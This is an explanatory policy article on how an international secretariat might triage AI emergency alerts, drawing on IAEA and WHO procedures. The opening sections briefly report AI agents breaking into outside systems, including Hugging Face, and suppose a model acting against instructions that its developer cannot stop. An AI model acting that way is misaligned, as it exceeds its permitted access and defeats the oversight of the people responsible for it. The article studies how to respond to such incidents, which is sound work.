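# Can an international secretariat judge AI emergency alerts? Technical triage, the IAEA and WHO precedents, and staffing

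## What has to be decided when an AI emergency alert arrives?

An international secretariat is the permanent staff that serves an organisation's member states. Most of its work is slow, such as preparing meetings, collecting statistics and drafting standards, but a few secretariats also run an emergency desk. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna takes reports of nuclear and radiation accidents at any hour, and the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva does much the same for disease outbreaks. A comparable desk for artificial intelligence would receive alerts. An alert is any message that an AI emergency may be under way, whether it comes from a state, a company, a researcher or a newspaper. It is also a notification if the sender is a state or company that has a formal duty to send it or has formally undertaken to. States would normally send alerts through a contact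 point, the national office authorised to send and answer such messages day and night.

A model is a program trained on very large amounts of data to produce text, code or other output. A developer is a company that trains and runs advanced AI models. A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, open files and log in to accounts over many steps without a person approving each one. Logs are time-stamped records of what a model or agent did and on which machine.

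A sender might report that AI agents have broken into outside systems. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models did this in 2026 to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The sender might instead report that someone has stolen a model's weights, that a model has given a would-be attacker real help with a biological weapon, or that a developer has lost control of a model, meaning that it acts against instructions and the developer cannot reliably stop it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues add less clear-cut possibilities in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House. One is a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers that takes down the banks and health services that depend on them. They expect such crises to set off others, as when a cyberattack causes a market panic.

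### Five steps, and an invented alert

In a hypothetical alert, a state's contact point reports at 02:00 UTC, the middle of the night in Geneva and early evening in California, that agents apparently run by a developer in another state are inside hospital networks in three countries. Such a case is plausible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the United States and China would probably concentrate on incidents with serious physical or economic harm, and gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

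Triage, the first quick judgement of an AI emergency alert, has five steps: authenticate the sender, judge credibility, judge severity, judge urgency, and choose an outcome.

Authentication means confirming that the message comes from the sender it names. The duty officer can do this in minutes by calling back on a number that the state registered in advance or by checking a digital signature. This does not show that the report is correct, because a genuine contact point can pass on a mistaken report in good faith. Many alerts will also have no registered sender. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which records a closed session of 36 experts in London in December 2025, describes AI incidents as surfacing mainly through journalism, social media and litigation.

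An alert's credibility is the probability, on the evidence so far, that it is true. The hospital alert contains three claims that need separate probabilities: somebody is inside the networks, the intruders are AI agents rather than people, and the developer runs those agents, rather than a paying customer or a thief with copied weights. Suppose the duty officer thinks the intrusion is 95% likely, puts the chance that agents are responsible at 70% if the intrusion is real, and puts the chance that the developer runs them at 50% if they are agents. The probability that all three claims are true is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 33%. But a warning to other hospitals depends only on the first claim, which is close to certain. A secretariat that considered only whether the whole alert was true would hold back a warning it already had good grounds to send.

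Severity is how much harm the event has done or could do, and how far it could spread. Agents that can switch off the systems hospital wards run on could do more harm than agents that have only copied files from three hospitals, and at 02:00 nobody may know which kind they are dealing with.

Urgency is different from severity, though the two are easily confused. It depends on how soon a decision must be made to change anything. The theft of model weights may be a very severe event, but if the thief copied them a month ago, another hour of thought makes little difference. Agents that are moving from one hospital network to the next may have done little harm so far, but every hour of delay gives them more time to spread.

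The last step is to choose among four outcomes. Escalating means passing the alert up for international attention or action. Warning means telling those at risk, here probably the health authorities of the three countries and their neighbours, without asking anyone for collective action. Watching means keeping the file open, with a named question to answer and a time to look again. Closing means setting the alert aside and recording why. The duty officer can change the decision later. For example, an officer could reasonably warn at 03:00, escalate at 06:00 when a second country confirms the intrusion, and close two days later when the agents turn out to be part of an unannounced penetration test.

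### Where triage stops

An investigation reconstructs what happened and why from logs, interviews and copies of the affected machines, and it can take months. Verification means checking whether the event happened and is as described. It begins during triage and may well end long after, but the duty officer needs only enough verification to choose an outcome.

Assigning blame is a separate, political decision. Chatham House notes that the UK and the EU's joint attribution of a cyber threat to Russia in December 2024 worked as a political signal, while rival accounts of where Covid-19 came from fed division and conspiracy theories. With AI, fault is also hard to establish. According to The Future Society, developers know how a model behaves and the businesses that deploy it see what it does in the world, but confidentiality clauses typically keep each from seeing the other's data, so each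 can plausibly claim the fault began elsewhere. A duty officer who names a developer at 04:00 on the basis of the word "apparently" takes a side in a dispute that may last for years. The hospitals can start disconnecting machines without knowing the developer's name, but someone may have to call the developer early, since it may be the only party able to stop the agents.

Ministers decide whether to declare an emergency, or the head of an organisation does so under rules that its member states wrote. However, Chatham House recommends that governments prepare contingency powers that take effect automatically once events meet pre-defined conditions. If a secretariat's finding on severity were one of those conditions, the judgement of a staff member on the night shift would trigger the powers without a further decision by ministers, and governments would have a strong reason to pressure that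 person.

### The two errors

Triage can go wrong by escalating an alert that is untrue or minor (a false alarm) or by setting aside one that is true and serious (a miss).

No staff can eliminate both false alarms and misses, because changing the threshold to reduce one increases the other. Decision theory has a standard rule for choosing the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is true and grave, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from escalating and *p* × *M* from setting the alert aside, so escalating is better whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss would do 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the secretariat should escalate at any probability above 1%. Warning and watching do less harm than escalating when the alert is a false alarm, so they make sense at even lower probabilities.

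The trouble with the rule is that *F* grows with use, because every false alarm makes the next alert easier for governments to ignore. If they stop reading, every true alert that follows is in effect a miss. A desk that escalated at 1% could expect 99 false alarms for each real emergency among alerts at that threshold, and governments would soon stop paying attention.

The definition of "AI incident" affects the balance between missed warnings and noise before any officer has read a message. The experts convened by The Future Society had no agreed definition to work from. They observed that narrow definitions leave out near misses and early warning signs, while broad ones create too much noise. They distinguished damage-centred definitions, which require proven harm to health, property or rights, from concern-centred ones, which also include hazards that have not yet caused harm. If the agents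 in the hospital networks have only looked around by 02:00, a strict damage-centred definition might leave the contact point with nothing to report. The experts recommended a broad definition, with reporting compulsory for severe incidents and voluntary for near misses. That seems sensible for collecting alerts, but it leaves more of the sorting to whoever receives them.

### What exists in December 2026

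No worldwide body with a staffed duty to assess AI alerts is known to exist, though the evidence is some months old and would miss one founded later in 2026. In March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed candidates including the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the EU and the G20, and judged that none yet appeared well suited to handling a global AI crisis. They found that the UN did not have enough speed or technical capacity for the technology, although it had set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Chatham House also suggests, as a future step, that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies "could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents".

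The United States and China, the two leading governments in AI, have meanwhile started on something narrower, a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026, as Xi Jinping's visit to Washington ended, and called them "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". China confirmed the channel a day later but kept the word AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments are also holding a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which had its first round during trade talks earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

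The channel still looked unfinished in November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

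Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and China would each first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought this work would probably need dedicated technical staff. A Chinese commentary account, 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the November US-China dialogue to cover much the same questions, which triage depends on: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how fast, and with what information.

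It is unclear whether that round took place. The White House had promised it "by November" and Beijing "in November". The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November. Three days before that date, a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still carried a note that the talks were due that month. News coverage up to 4 December seems to contain no report that the two sides met or called off the talks.

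Even if the channel were finished, it would connect only the United States and China, so a contact point in any other state could not use it to report the hospital intrusion.

### Build the expertise, or relay to those who have it

There are two opposed views of what a worldwide secretariat should do with the hospital alert. The first is that it should build in-house expertise and judge the alert itself. It would employ people who can read an agent's logs, including on-call officers (specialists who must respond within a set time even when away from their desks), and keep a surge roster, a list of trained people it can call in for a large event. The advantage is independence, because a secretariat with its own specialists can tell a developer that its explanation does not fit the timestamps. The Future Society argues that transparency rules rest on the assumption that national regulators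 have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the authority to act on it, though in practice they rarely have both.

The other idea is that the secretariat should authenticate the message, pass it to those who can judge it, and circulate their answer. Chatham House gives the best case for something close to this. Private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. The national AI institutes that test advanced models for governments, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have agreements with leading developers that give them access other institutions lack. Chatham House therefore proposes that the institutes' international network should host rapid-response teams, starting among allied states that already share intelligence. It says a formal international organisation for AI crises "may be feasible in the future".

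In-house specialists are of limited use without evidence. Even an excellent duty officer with no logs to read can judge an alert only by the caller's manner. The specialists may not get the evidence they need. Wilkinson and colleagues think that China cannot accept verification that lets third parties see confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by international agreement.

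Relaying also runs into difficulty in the first hour. The secretariat would naturally send the question about the hospital alert to the national institute of the developer's home state, which has the best access but also a stake in the answer. Suppose the institute replies that the developer sees nothing unusual, while the state that raised the alert insists that the agents are still spreading. The secretariat then has incompatible messages from two member states. If nobody on its staff can weigh the technical grounds for either, it can choose between them only by rank.

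## How does the IAEA assess a nuclear alert with a small permanent staff?

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which opened in 2005, has staff who can assess the technical basis for what a state tells them. They can look at a reactor's pressure and temperature readings and work out what is probably happening inside. According to the IAEA's October 2024 article *From Preparedness to Resilience*, the centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby for a major emergency. These seem to be the newest published figures. The IAEA's 2020 fact sheet *IEC Incident and Emergency Centre* lists about 200 certified responders from all the agency's departments, so the reserve has probably changed little since then.

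Between emergencies, the 29 staff write guidance, train national officials, review countries' emergency plans and run exercises. In its operations manual for emergency assessments, the IAEA (2020) warns member states that the centre may have to decline invitations to member states' own exercises because its resources are limited.

### The first half-hour

A state's contact point can reach the IAEA's emergency centre by telephone, fax, email or video call, or through a secure website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). The centre can be reached at any hour, but it has a full crew day and night only in its highest response mode. At night, UN security staff in the Security Control Centre watch for messages. They would be guarding the Vienna International Centre, the office complex where the IAEA has its headquarters, anyway, so the agency gets a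 round-the-clock warning point without keeping its own specialists awake. The guards cannot judge a reactor accident themselves, so they need to know whom to call.

The IAEA keeps seven people on call at all times. An emergency response manager runs the response. Four specialists cover nuclear installations, radiation safety, nuclear security (including theft and sabotage) and external events that can damage a plant, such as earthquakes. A public information officer deals with the press, and a logistics officer arranges practical support. Four specialists is a small number for every reactor type and radiation source in the world, but they only have to handle the initial response, and they hand over to a larger technical team if the event looks serious.

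The manual contains time targets for a General Emergency at a nuclear installation. This is the most serious class of emergency, in which a release that threatens people outside the site has begun or may well begin. In the manual, the "accident state" is the country where the event occurred.

| Step | Who acts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the IAEA | Accident state | Within 2 hours of learning of the General Emergency |
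| Acknowledge the message | Centre | Within 15 minutes of receiving it |
| Telephone the sender to authenticate and verify | Centre | Within 30 minutes of receiving it |
| Telephone the centre if no acknowledgement has come | Accident state | 30 minutes after sending |
| Send further information | Accident state | Within 4 hours of the first message |
| Comment on a draft assessment | Accident state | 30 minutes, unless both sides agree otherwise |

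States account for most of the delay these targets allow. If a plant operator tells its national authority at midnight, the IAEA's centre in Vienna may not hear until 02:00. It should then acknowledge the message by 02:15 and finish its call by 02:30, but the next batch of information may not arrive until 06:00. The IAEA encourages states to warn their neighbours immediately.

The centre authenticates a message by telephone. The IAEA defines verification more narrowly than usual, as "confirming that the information in a message is properly understood". If a state reports that a reactor has lost cooling, the verification call establishes that the sender means lost cooling and that nobody has mistranslated a term or ticked the wrong box. The call does not establish whether the reactor has actually lost cooling. The IAEA makes little attempt to find that out in the first half-hour, and any such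 checking comes later, as part of what it calls assessment.

Deciding whom to tell takes almost no judgement either. After a General Emergency at a power plant, the centre publishes the message on USIE, alerts the contact points of all states within 1,000 km (50 km for a research reactor), and telephones any that fail to confirm receipt. Contact points in all other countries get a copy. A rule based on distance works because wind carries radioactivity outwards from a known place, and an officer can apply it without knowing any physics. Agents that spread through the internet have no comparable radius, so an AI secretariat would need another rule, perhaps based on which software the victims share.

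The centre has three response modes: normal, basic and full. In normal mode, the on-call officers handle whatever comes in. In basic or full mode, trained experts form a technical team and begin an assessment. Full mode runs round the clock, with roughly 20 to 30 people on a shift. Three shifts a day would take 60 to 90 people, two to three times the permanent staff, so most have to come from the standby pool. Members of the pool train every year, according to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency System*.

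The centre switches to full mode when a report meets set criteria. The IAEA's example is a declared emergency at a nuclear power plant. The plant operator and its government declare that emergency, so for the gravest class of accident, the state where it happens has in effect decided to escalate before the message reaches Vienna. This spares the duty officer a hard choice, but it also means that a state that is slow or unwilling to declare an emergency can delay the centre's full response.

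### New Year's Day 2024

The centre's response to an earthquake in Japan shows the system working well in a case that turned out to be minor. According to the IAEA's October 2024 article, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa Prefecture at 08:10 Vienna time on 1 January 2024, a public holiday. Just over an hour later, the emergency response manager received a message through USIE that the earthquake had potentially affected six nuclear power plants. Japan reported no abnormalities and began detailed inspections. At midday it sent an update that all the country's nuclear plants were operating normally. Other countries received the update through USIE within seconds, and the IAEA posted on social media that it was in contact with the Japanese authorities and that there was no cause for concern.

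The article does not give a time zone for "midday". The reassurance came 3 hours and 50 minutes after the earthquake if it means Vienna time, or 4 hours and 50 minutes after if it means UTC. Either way, foreign governments had an official answer the same day, and the agency needed only a few people to supply it.

But all the facts in that answer came from Japan. Nothing in the IAEA's account suggests that the centre checked the plants' condition independently, and it could hardly have sent anyone to look in four or five hours. Early reports after a large earthquake are also often incomplete. Hokuriku Electric, which owns the Shika plant close to the epicentre, later raised its estimate of how much oil had leaked from a damaged transformer there. The leak did not endanger the public, but an update from midday on the first day could not have included the corrected figure. The centre relied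 on Japan, which had every reason to be open and had a regulator able to inspect the plants.

Before Japan's first message arrived, an expert who knew the state of the Shika plant could still judge how urgent the alert was. Its two reactors had been shut down since 2011. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor stops, but far less of it after more than a decade, so a rapid meltdown was not a realistic possibility that morning.

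### A role that came after Fukushima

Until 2011 the centre mostly passed on messages and arranged help. Two treaties adopted after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster defined this role. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident obliges states to report accidents that could affect other countries, and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency organises aid for a state that asks for it.

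On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down over the following days. Foreign governments had to decide whether to move their citizens without a common forecast. Japan evacuated people within 20 km of the plant, while the United States advised Americans within about 80 km to leave.

The IAEA had published procedures for assessing reactor accidents in the late 1990s and had used them in exercises and real emergencies. But its member states had not given it the role of telling the world how an accident was likely to develop. They changed that in September 2011, when they unanimously adopted the IAEA Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which asked the secretariat to analyse the available information in a nuclear emergency and give a "prognosis of possible scenarios". The IAEA manual describes this as an addition to the secretariat's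 existing roles. Elena Buglova calls it a new role and a lesson from Fukushima in *Role of IAEA in assessment and prognosis*, a slide presentation for the centre.

The agency now calls the work "assessment and prognosis". Assessment means judging the situation and its possible consequences, and prognosis means forecasting how the emergency will probably develop. The Action Plan referred to nuclear emergencies, which the IAEA at first took to mean those at power plants. In 2013 the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all member states, clarified that the role covered every nuclear or radiological emergency. A dedicated series of exercises followed in 2014. The IAEA's *EPR Insights* (2017) reports that the agency also tested its new tools with member states, which took part in exercises and evaluated the results, including material for press releases.

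So the agency's experts were able to make forecasts for years before they had a mandate to, and states agreed to one only after a disaster. An AI secretariat could likewise hire excellent specialists but have a founding text that allows them only to forward messages, not to comment on them.

### What an assessment is made from

Buglova says the main goal is to work out where people need protection and what kind, and to advise the accident state and others that the accident might affect. The team asks whether the public and the emergency workers are safe and will stay safe. It also asks whether measures such as evacuation are doing more good than harm, since a rushed evacuation can kill hospital patients.

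The IAEA divides the information it needs into two kinds. Static technical parameters are facts that a state can share years in advance, such as reactor diagrams, the normal temperature of the cooling circuit, and the pressure that the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) is designed to withstand. The agency keeps much of this in databases, partly so that it doesn't have to question engineers who are busy with an accident. Dynamic information exists only once the emergency has begun. It includes the current pressure in the containment, which safety systems still work, whether the barriers holding in radioactive material are intact, and which areas the authorities have evacuated.

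The reactor assessment tool combines the two. It turns the safety data a state supplies into colour-coded diagrams of the plant's condition that officials without a nuclear background can follow. The reasoning behind a forecast can be simple. Suppose a containment has a design pressure of 4 bar, and the state reports 3.0 bar at 09:00 and 3.6 bar at noon. The pressure is rising by 0.2 bar an hour, so if nothing changes it will reach the design limit at 14:00. That is a sensible deadline for deciding about evacuation, although containments normally withstand more than their design pressure. A specialist would also ask whether the pressure gauge still had reliable power, since operators at Fukushima lost many of their instruments when the electricity failed.

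Estimating the dose of radiation that people downwind will receive takes other data. In a simplified form,

dose ≈ *Q* × *D* × *K*

where *Q* is the amount of radioactive material released, *D* is the exposure in the air at a given place per unit released, and *K* is the dose that a person receives per unit of that exposure. Scientists have published values of *K*. The weather largely determines *D*, and the IAEA can get help with it from eight regional centres of the World Meteorological Organization, which model how airborne radioactivity spreads. Early in an accident, *Q* depends on what has happened inside the plant, which the accident state knows best. If its figure for *Q* is ten times too low, the estimated dose will be ten times too low as well, however good the weather model is.

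The IAEA's web page *Assessment and prognosis* lists technical information from the accident state first among the things the agency bases its work on. The manual states that the IAEA "will rely on the authorities of the Accident State" for information about conditions on and around the site. When the technical team needs more, it telephones the state's own experts, ideally for no more than five minutes, because they are busy responding to the accident.

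Buglova acknowledges that late or missing data delay the assessment, but says the IAEA designed the process to cope with minimal information. In such cases, the team can make what she calls a "reasonably bounding" estimate, a plausible upper limit on how severe the emergency could be. For example, a reactor's size and type limit how much radioactive material it can contain. Such an estimate can justify precautions, but it is a poor guide to when they can end.

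### Agreeing the text with the accident state

If the team needs outside help, the agency can send the accident state's data to experts in other countries through its Response and Assistance Network (RANET) and ask for a parallel assessment. The centre combines the results into a draft report or public statement. If a supporting country cannot agree to the joint wording, the published text leaves out its contribution, and so would not show that the experts had disagreed.

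The draft then goes to the accident state, which by default has 30 minutes to comment. The centre accepts minor comments, such as a more recent measurement. Experts from both sides try to settle major comments, such as those about the reasons for an evacuation order, by telephone or video. If they fail, the dispute goes to a steering group under the IAEA's Director General, who takes it up with senior officials in that state. If the centre thinks the state is protecting its public badly, it contacts the state immediately and raises its concerns there first.

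The manual provides for sharing reports and statements on which the parties have reached a consensus, but it contains no procedure for publishing an assessment that the accident state continues to reject. Buglova's slides promise only that the IAEA will not give the public an assessment without the state's knowledge, which does not require the state's agreement. A Director General might be willing to publish over a government's objections, but the staff who drafted the assessment could not count on it.

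This caution makes sense because the accident state's engineers usually know more than anyone at the IAEA, and two official accounts of the same reactor could confuse people deciding whether to leave home. The state must also still protect its people and keep them informed. According to the manual, the IAEA's assessment "does not replace the responsibility of an Accident State to perform its own assessment". The arrangement also keeps other countries informed, because the centre continues to forward the state's messages to them while it negotiates over its own conclusions.

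### Ruthenium-106, autumn 2017

In 2017 the IAEA had to deal with a radioactive release without knowing which state to contact. In late September and early October, the filters that laboratories across much of Europe use to test air for radioactivity picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope produced when uranium splits in a reactor. No state reported an accident that could explain it.

The IAEA collected measurements from its member states and circulated them. Laboratories in many countries had independently detected ruthenium, which confirmed the release without relying on any one government's word. The measurements also showed that the levels were too low to harm people in Europe. The filters held almost nothing but ruthenium, whereas a damaged reactor would have released a mixture that included iodine and caesium, so the source was probably a plant that handles spent fuel or separates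 radioactive materials. The IAEA found that no satellite carrying ruthenium had come down in that period, contrary to suggestions that one had burned up in the atmosphere.

To find the source, scientists ran the dose calculation backwards. If a filter shows how much ruthenium was in the air, and a weather model gives *D*, dividing one by the other gives *Q*. But *D* depends on where and when the release took place, and nobody knew either. Scientists therefore had to test many possible places and times to see which reproduced the pattern of measurements across the continent. In November 2017 the French radiation safety institute IRSN estimated that 100 to 300 terabecquerels had escaped in the last week of September, most plausibly somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, but it could not identify the exact site. A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.

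Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues narrowed this down in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017* (2019), using about 1,100 measurements from air and 200 from fallout on the ground. They compared ruthenium-106, half of which decays in about a year, with traces of ruthenium-103, half of which decays in about 39 days. Because ruthenium-103 decays faster, its share falls as the fuel ages. They estimated that the fuel was about two years old, which is young for fuel in a reprocessing plant, and concluded that the release probably came from such a plant in the southern Urals, possibly Russia's Mayak complex.

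In November 2017, Russia's weather service confirmed that its stations near Mayak had recorded very high levels of ruthenium, but Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied that any of its plants was responsible. Measurements from abroad could not show which equipment had failed or whether workers at the site had inhaled dangerous amounts. Only people with access to the plant could answer those questions, and the IAEA had no power to make them answer.

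A larger staff in Vienna would probably not have learned much more. More modellers might have narrowed down the region faster, but they could not have inspected a plant remotely. The agency could say as much as it did because European countries had run air filters for decades and because radioactivity crosses borders whether or not a government admits to releasing it. In contrast, an AI model that misbehaves inside its developer's data centre leaves nothing for a foreign laboratory to detect until it reaches someone else's computers.

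### What the experts add

Since 2017, radiation monitoring has also proved useful in wartime, when neither side's account is reliable. On 28 February 2026, during Israeli and American attacks on Iran, the IAEA said it was in permanent contact with countries in the region and had so far seen no evidence of any radiological impact (Report, *IAEA says no changes in Iran's radiological situation*, 2026). The agency runs a system that displays radiation readings from many countries and compares them with levels, calculated in advance, above which people should shelter or leave. However, states supply these readings voluntarily.

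Interpreting a normal reading still takes some expertise. UNN's *IAEA found no signs of radioactive contamination after airstrikes on Iranian territory* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, took the absence of any rise in radiation as a sign that reactor containments were intact. That goes too far, because a bomb can wreck a nuclear building without releasing enough material for distant monitors to detect, and a containment can be damaged while the fuel inside remains sealed. The IAEA was more careful with the same data and, by UNN's account, declined to comment on whether the strikes had aimed at nuclear sites.

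In-house experts are also useful when a cooperating state sends messages that seem inconsistent. Suppose a contact point reports that cooling has resumed at a reactor, then reports an hour later that the containment pressure is still rising. A clerk would forward both messages, but a nuclear installation specialist would see that they may conflict and ask where the steam was coming from. The state might have a good explanation, or it might discover that a valve had stuck. Very few people are needed to ask such a question, provided they know reactors well enough to think of it and the state responds.

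The experts cannot make a state answer, and a detailed review takes time even when the state cooperates. After an incident at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May 2026, the UAE government asked for an IAEA mission to review the plant's performance and the operator's actions. The mission finished its visit on 20 October, five months after the incident, and found that the operator had managed it effectively, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA commends UAE’s emergency response to May 17 Barakah nuclear plant incident* (2026).

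## How does WHO sort and verify reports of outbreaks?

The IAEA's emergency centre usually starts work when a state sends it a message. WHO receives messages from states too, but it also searches news reports, social media and other public sources for signs of outbreaks, because a government may hear about an outbreak late or prefer to keep quiet about it. The drawback is that WHO has to discard nearly everything it finds this way.

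WHO calls each incoming report a signal. Software collects the signals, and public health intelligence specialists decide which ones to examine further. If a signal could be serious, WHO asks the government concerned whether the event is real. It then assesses the risk and decides whom to tell.

### The weekly counts

In June 2026 WHO began publishing weekly counts of this work in its *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). The first counts cover 15 to 21 June, when WHO screened about 666,000 signals. The following week it screened more signals but found fewer that needed detailed assessment, and the week after that it found only 14 that did.

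| | 15–21 June | 22–28 June | 29 June–5 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals screened | 666,000 | 760,000 | 672,000 |
| Signals categorised | 36 | 26 | 14 |
| Unique signals | 33 | 23 | 13 |
| Signals escalated | 23 | 19 | 8 |
| New events verified | 4 | 5 | 2 |

WHO categorises a signal if it meets the thresholds for detailed assessment. Unique signals are those left after staff remove duplicate reports. "Escalated" here means that WHO passes the signal on for operational attention within the organisation, which is a narrower meaning than elsewhere in this subject and does not commit any government to anything.

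The first step removes almost all signals. WHO categorised one signal in about 18,500 in the first week and one in 48,000 in the third. It discards a much smaller share after that, and escalated between 62% and 83% of the unique signals. About 100,000 signals came in each day, but only two to five a day needed detailed assessment. The raw total is a poor guide to the amount of expert work, because it was almost the same in the first and third weeks while the number of categorised signals fell by more than half.

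The four verified events need not have come from that week's 23 escalated signals, so the ratio of about one in six is not a reliable estimate of how often WHO confirms a signal. A government may take days to reply, so an event that WHO verified on 16 June could have begun as a signal on 10 June. Health ministries also report some events directly to WHO, and these never pass through the screening.

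Older figures give a different ratio. Hamblion's *IHR Operational Processes*, a slide presentation from WHO's public health intelligence unit, gives monthly averages of 60,000 items scanned, 1,000 relevant signals, 40 signals highlighted for the emergencies programme and 35 new events. WHO (2025) repeats those figures and adds that the process starts with 9 million pieces of information a month. The 2026 counts work out at about 3 million a month, which matches neither the 9 million nor the 60,000. WHO is probably now counting at a different stage, so the difference between the two sets of numbers is not reliable evidence of a trend.

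These figures count the signals that WHO staff kept. They omit signals that staff discarded but that later turned out to be real outbreaks, so they don't show how many outbreaks WHO missed. A secretariat that published only such counts could look efficient even if its threshold for keeping signals was much too high.

The signals in those three weeks were varied for a health organisation, and included a missing radioactive source in the Americas, counterfeit medicines, an earthquake, and a mass death of seals from bird flu. The list for Africa included "not yet diagnosed disease" every week, so WHO can start work on a cluster of deaths before anyone knows the cause. An AI desk would need a similar category for cases such as the hospital alert, where an intruder is inside the networks but nobody has established who or what it is.

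### What WHO may do with an unofficial report

WHO's powers come from the International Health Regulations, a legally binding agreement among 196 states. WHO's member states amended the regulations in 2024. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 states. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the new wording.

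The Regulations require states to notify WHO of any event on their territory that may be a public health emergency of international concern. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. Hamblion counts nearly 5,000 events reported to WHO between 2007 and 2022, but only seven declared emergencies.

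A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, which it does using a short set of questions in an annex. Hamblion adds that national authorities are expected to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A rural clinic could still see unexplained deaths for weeks without its government missing either deadline, if nobody has told the officials who assess events.

Article 9 fills this gap by allowing WHO to use reports from other sources, such as the press, a charity or another government. WHO must assess such a report and pass the information to the state where the event is reportedly happening. Before acting on the report, WHO must consult that state and try to get the report verified. If imported or exported cases or contaminated goods give a state evidence of a risk outside its territory, it must also tell WHO, within 24 hours if practicable.

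WHO may keep an unofficial source confidential "only where it is duly justified". This rule does little harm in public health, where most sources are newspapers and websites. It would work badly for AI, because the first person to know that a developer has lost control of a model may be one of its employees. An AI secretariat that had to justify keeping employees' names confidential would probably receive few reports from them.

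Under Article 10, WHO must ask the state to verify any unofficial report of an event that may be an international emergency. Within 24 hours the state must send a first reply or acknowledgement, along with whatever public health information it has. The Regulations define verification as the state providing information that confirms the status of an event on its territory. In that sense only a government can verify an outbreak, even if WHO's own doctors have examined the patients. The IAEA uses the same word for checking that it has understood a message. An AI secretariat would have to decide which meaning to use before it promised verified alerts.

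WHO must also offer to help the state assess how far the disease could spread and whether the control measures are adequate, and it can offer to mobilise help for an assessment on site. If the state refuses, Article 10 says that WHO "should" share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it, taking into account the views of the state concerned. Before the 2024 amendments, it said "may". The change is small but useful to the staff. They still have to judge whether the risk is large enough, but if it is, they now have to explain a decision not to share the information, and they can tell an angry government that they followed the text.

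Article 11 requires WHO to send other states the information they need to respond to a risk, in confidence and as soon as possible. However, WHO generally may not pass on what a state has told it through a notification or consultation unless, for example, WHO has declared an international emergency or confirmed international spread, or there is evidence that the state lacks the capacity to stop the disease. These restrictions do not cover information from newspapers and other unofficial sources, so WHO can share a rumour it found itself more freely than a ministry's confidential report. Governments therefore have a reason to report early, because WHO will not automatically make their reports public.

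### How long states take to answer

WHO publishes little about how quickly it verifies reports. The most specific figure seems to be Hamblion's, that 66% of responses to WHO's requests in 2022 arrived in 24 to 48 hours. If she means within 48 hours, about a third took more than twice the 24 hours that the Regulations allow for a first reply. She does not say how long the slower replies took, or how many replies were only acknowledgements. A proper study would separate acknowledgements from substantive replies, since a ministry can answer within an hour that it is looking into the matter and send its laboratory results a week later.

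A day's wait is tolerable for many diseases. People who catch the Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, fall ill 2 to 21 days later, so an extra day usually means some more infections among people close to the patients. A one-day deadline would be too long for the hospital alert. If the secretariat asked the developer's home state for verification at 02:30, a reply at 02:00 the next day would be on time, but the agents would have had almost 24 hours to move through other hospitals' networks.

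### Who assesses the risk

According to WHO's *Alert and response* (2026), staff make an initial risk assessment of every event that WHO has verified. A smaller number get a fuller rapid risk assessment, which WHO's *Rapid risk assessment* says is for events that could overwhelm the country concerned, have international implications or need WHO's operational support. Hamblion puts the average at five rapid risk assessments a month.

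WHO has three levels: headquarters in Geneva, six regional offices and 146 country offices. Hamblion says that all three take part in the work, along with WHO's technical teams, and that WHO can consult outside experts if it chooses. This division makes sense because each level tends to know different things. Staff in a country office can call the ministry and may know which hospitals have isolation beds. The regional office can compare how well neighbouring countries could cope, and headquarters has specialists in particular diseases and in laboratory methods.

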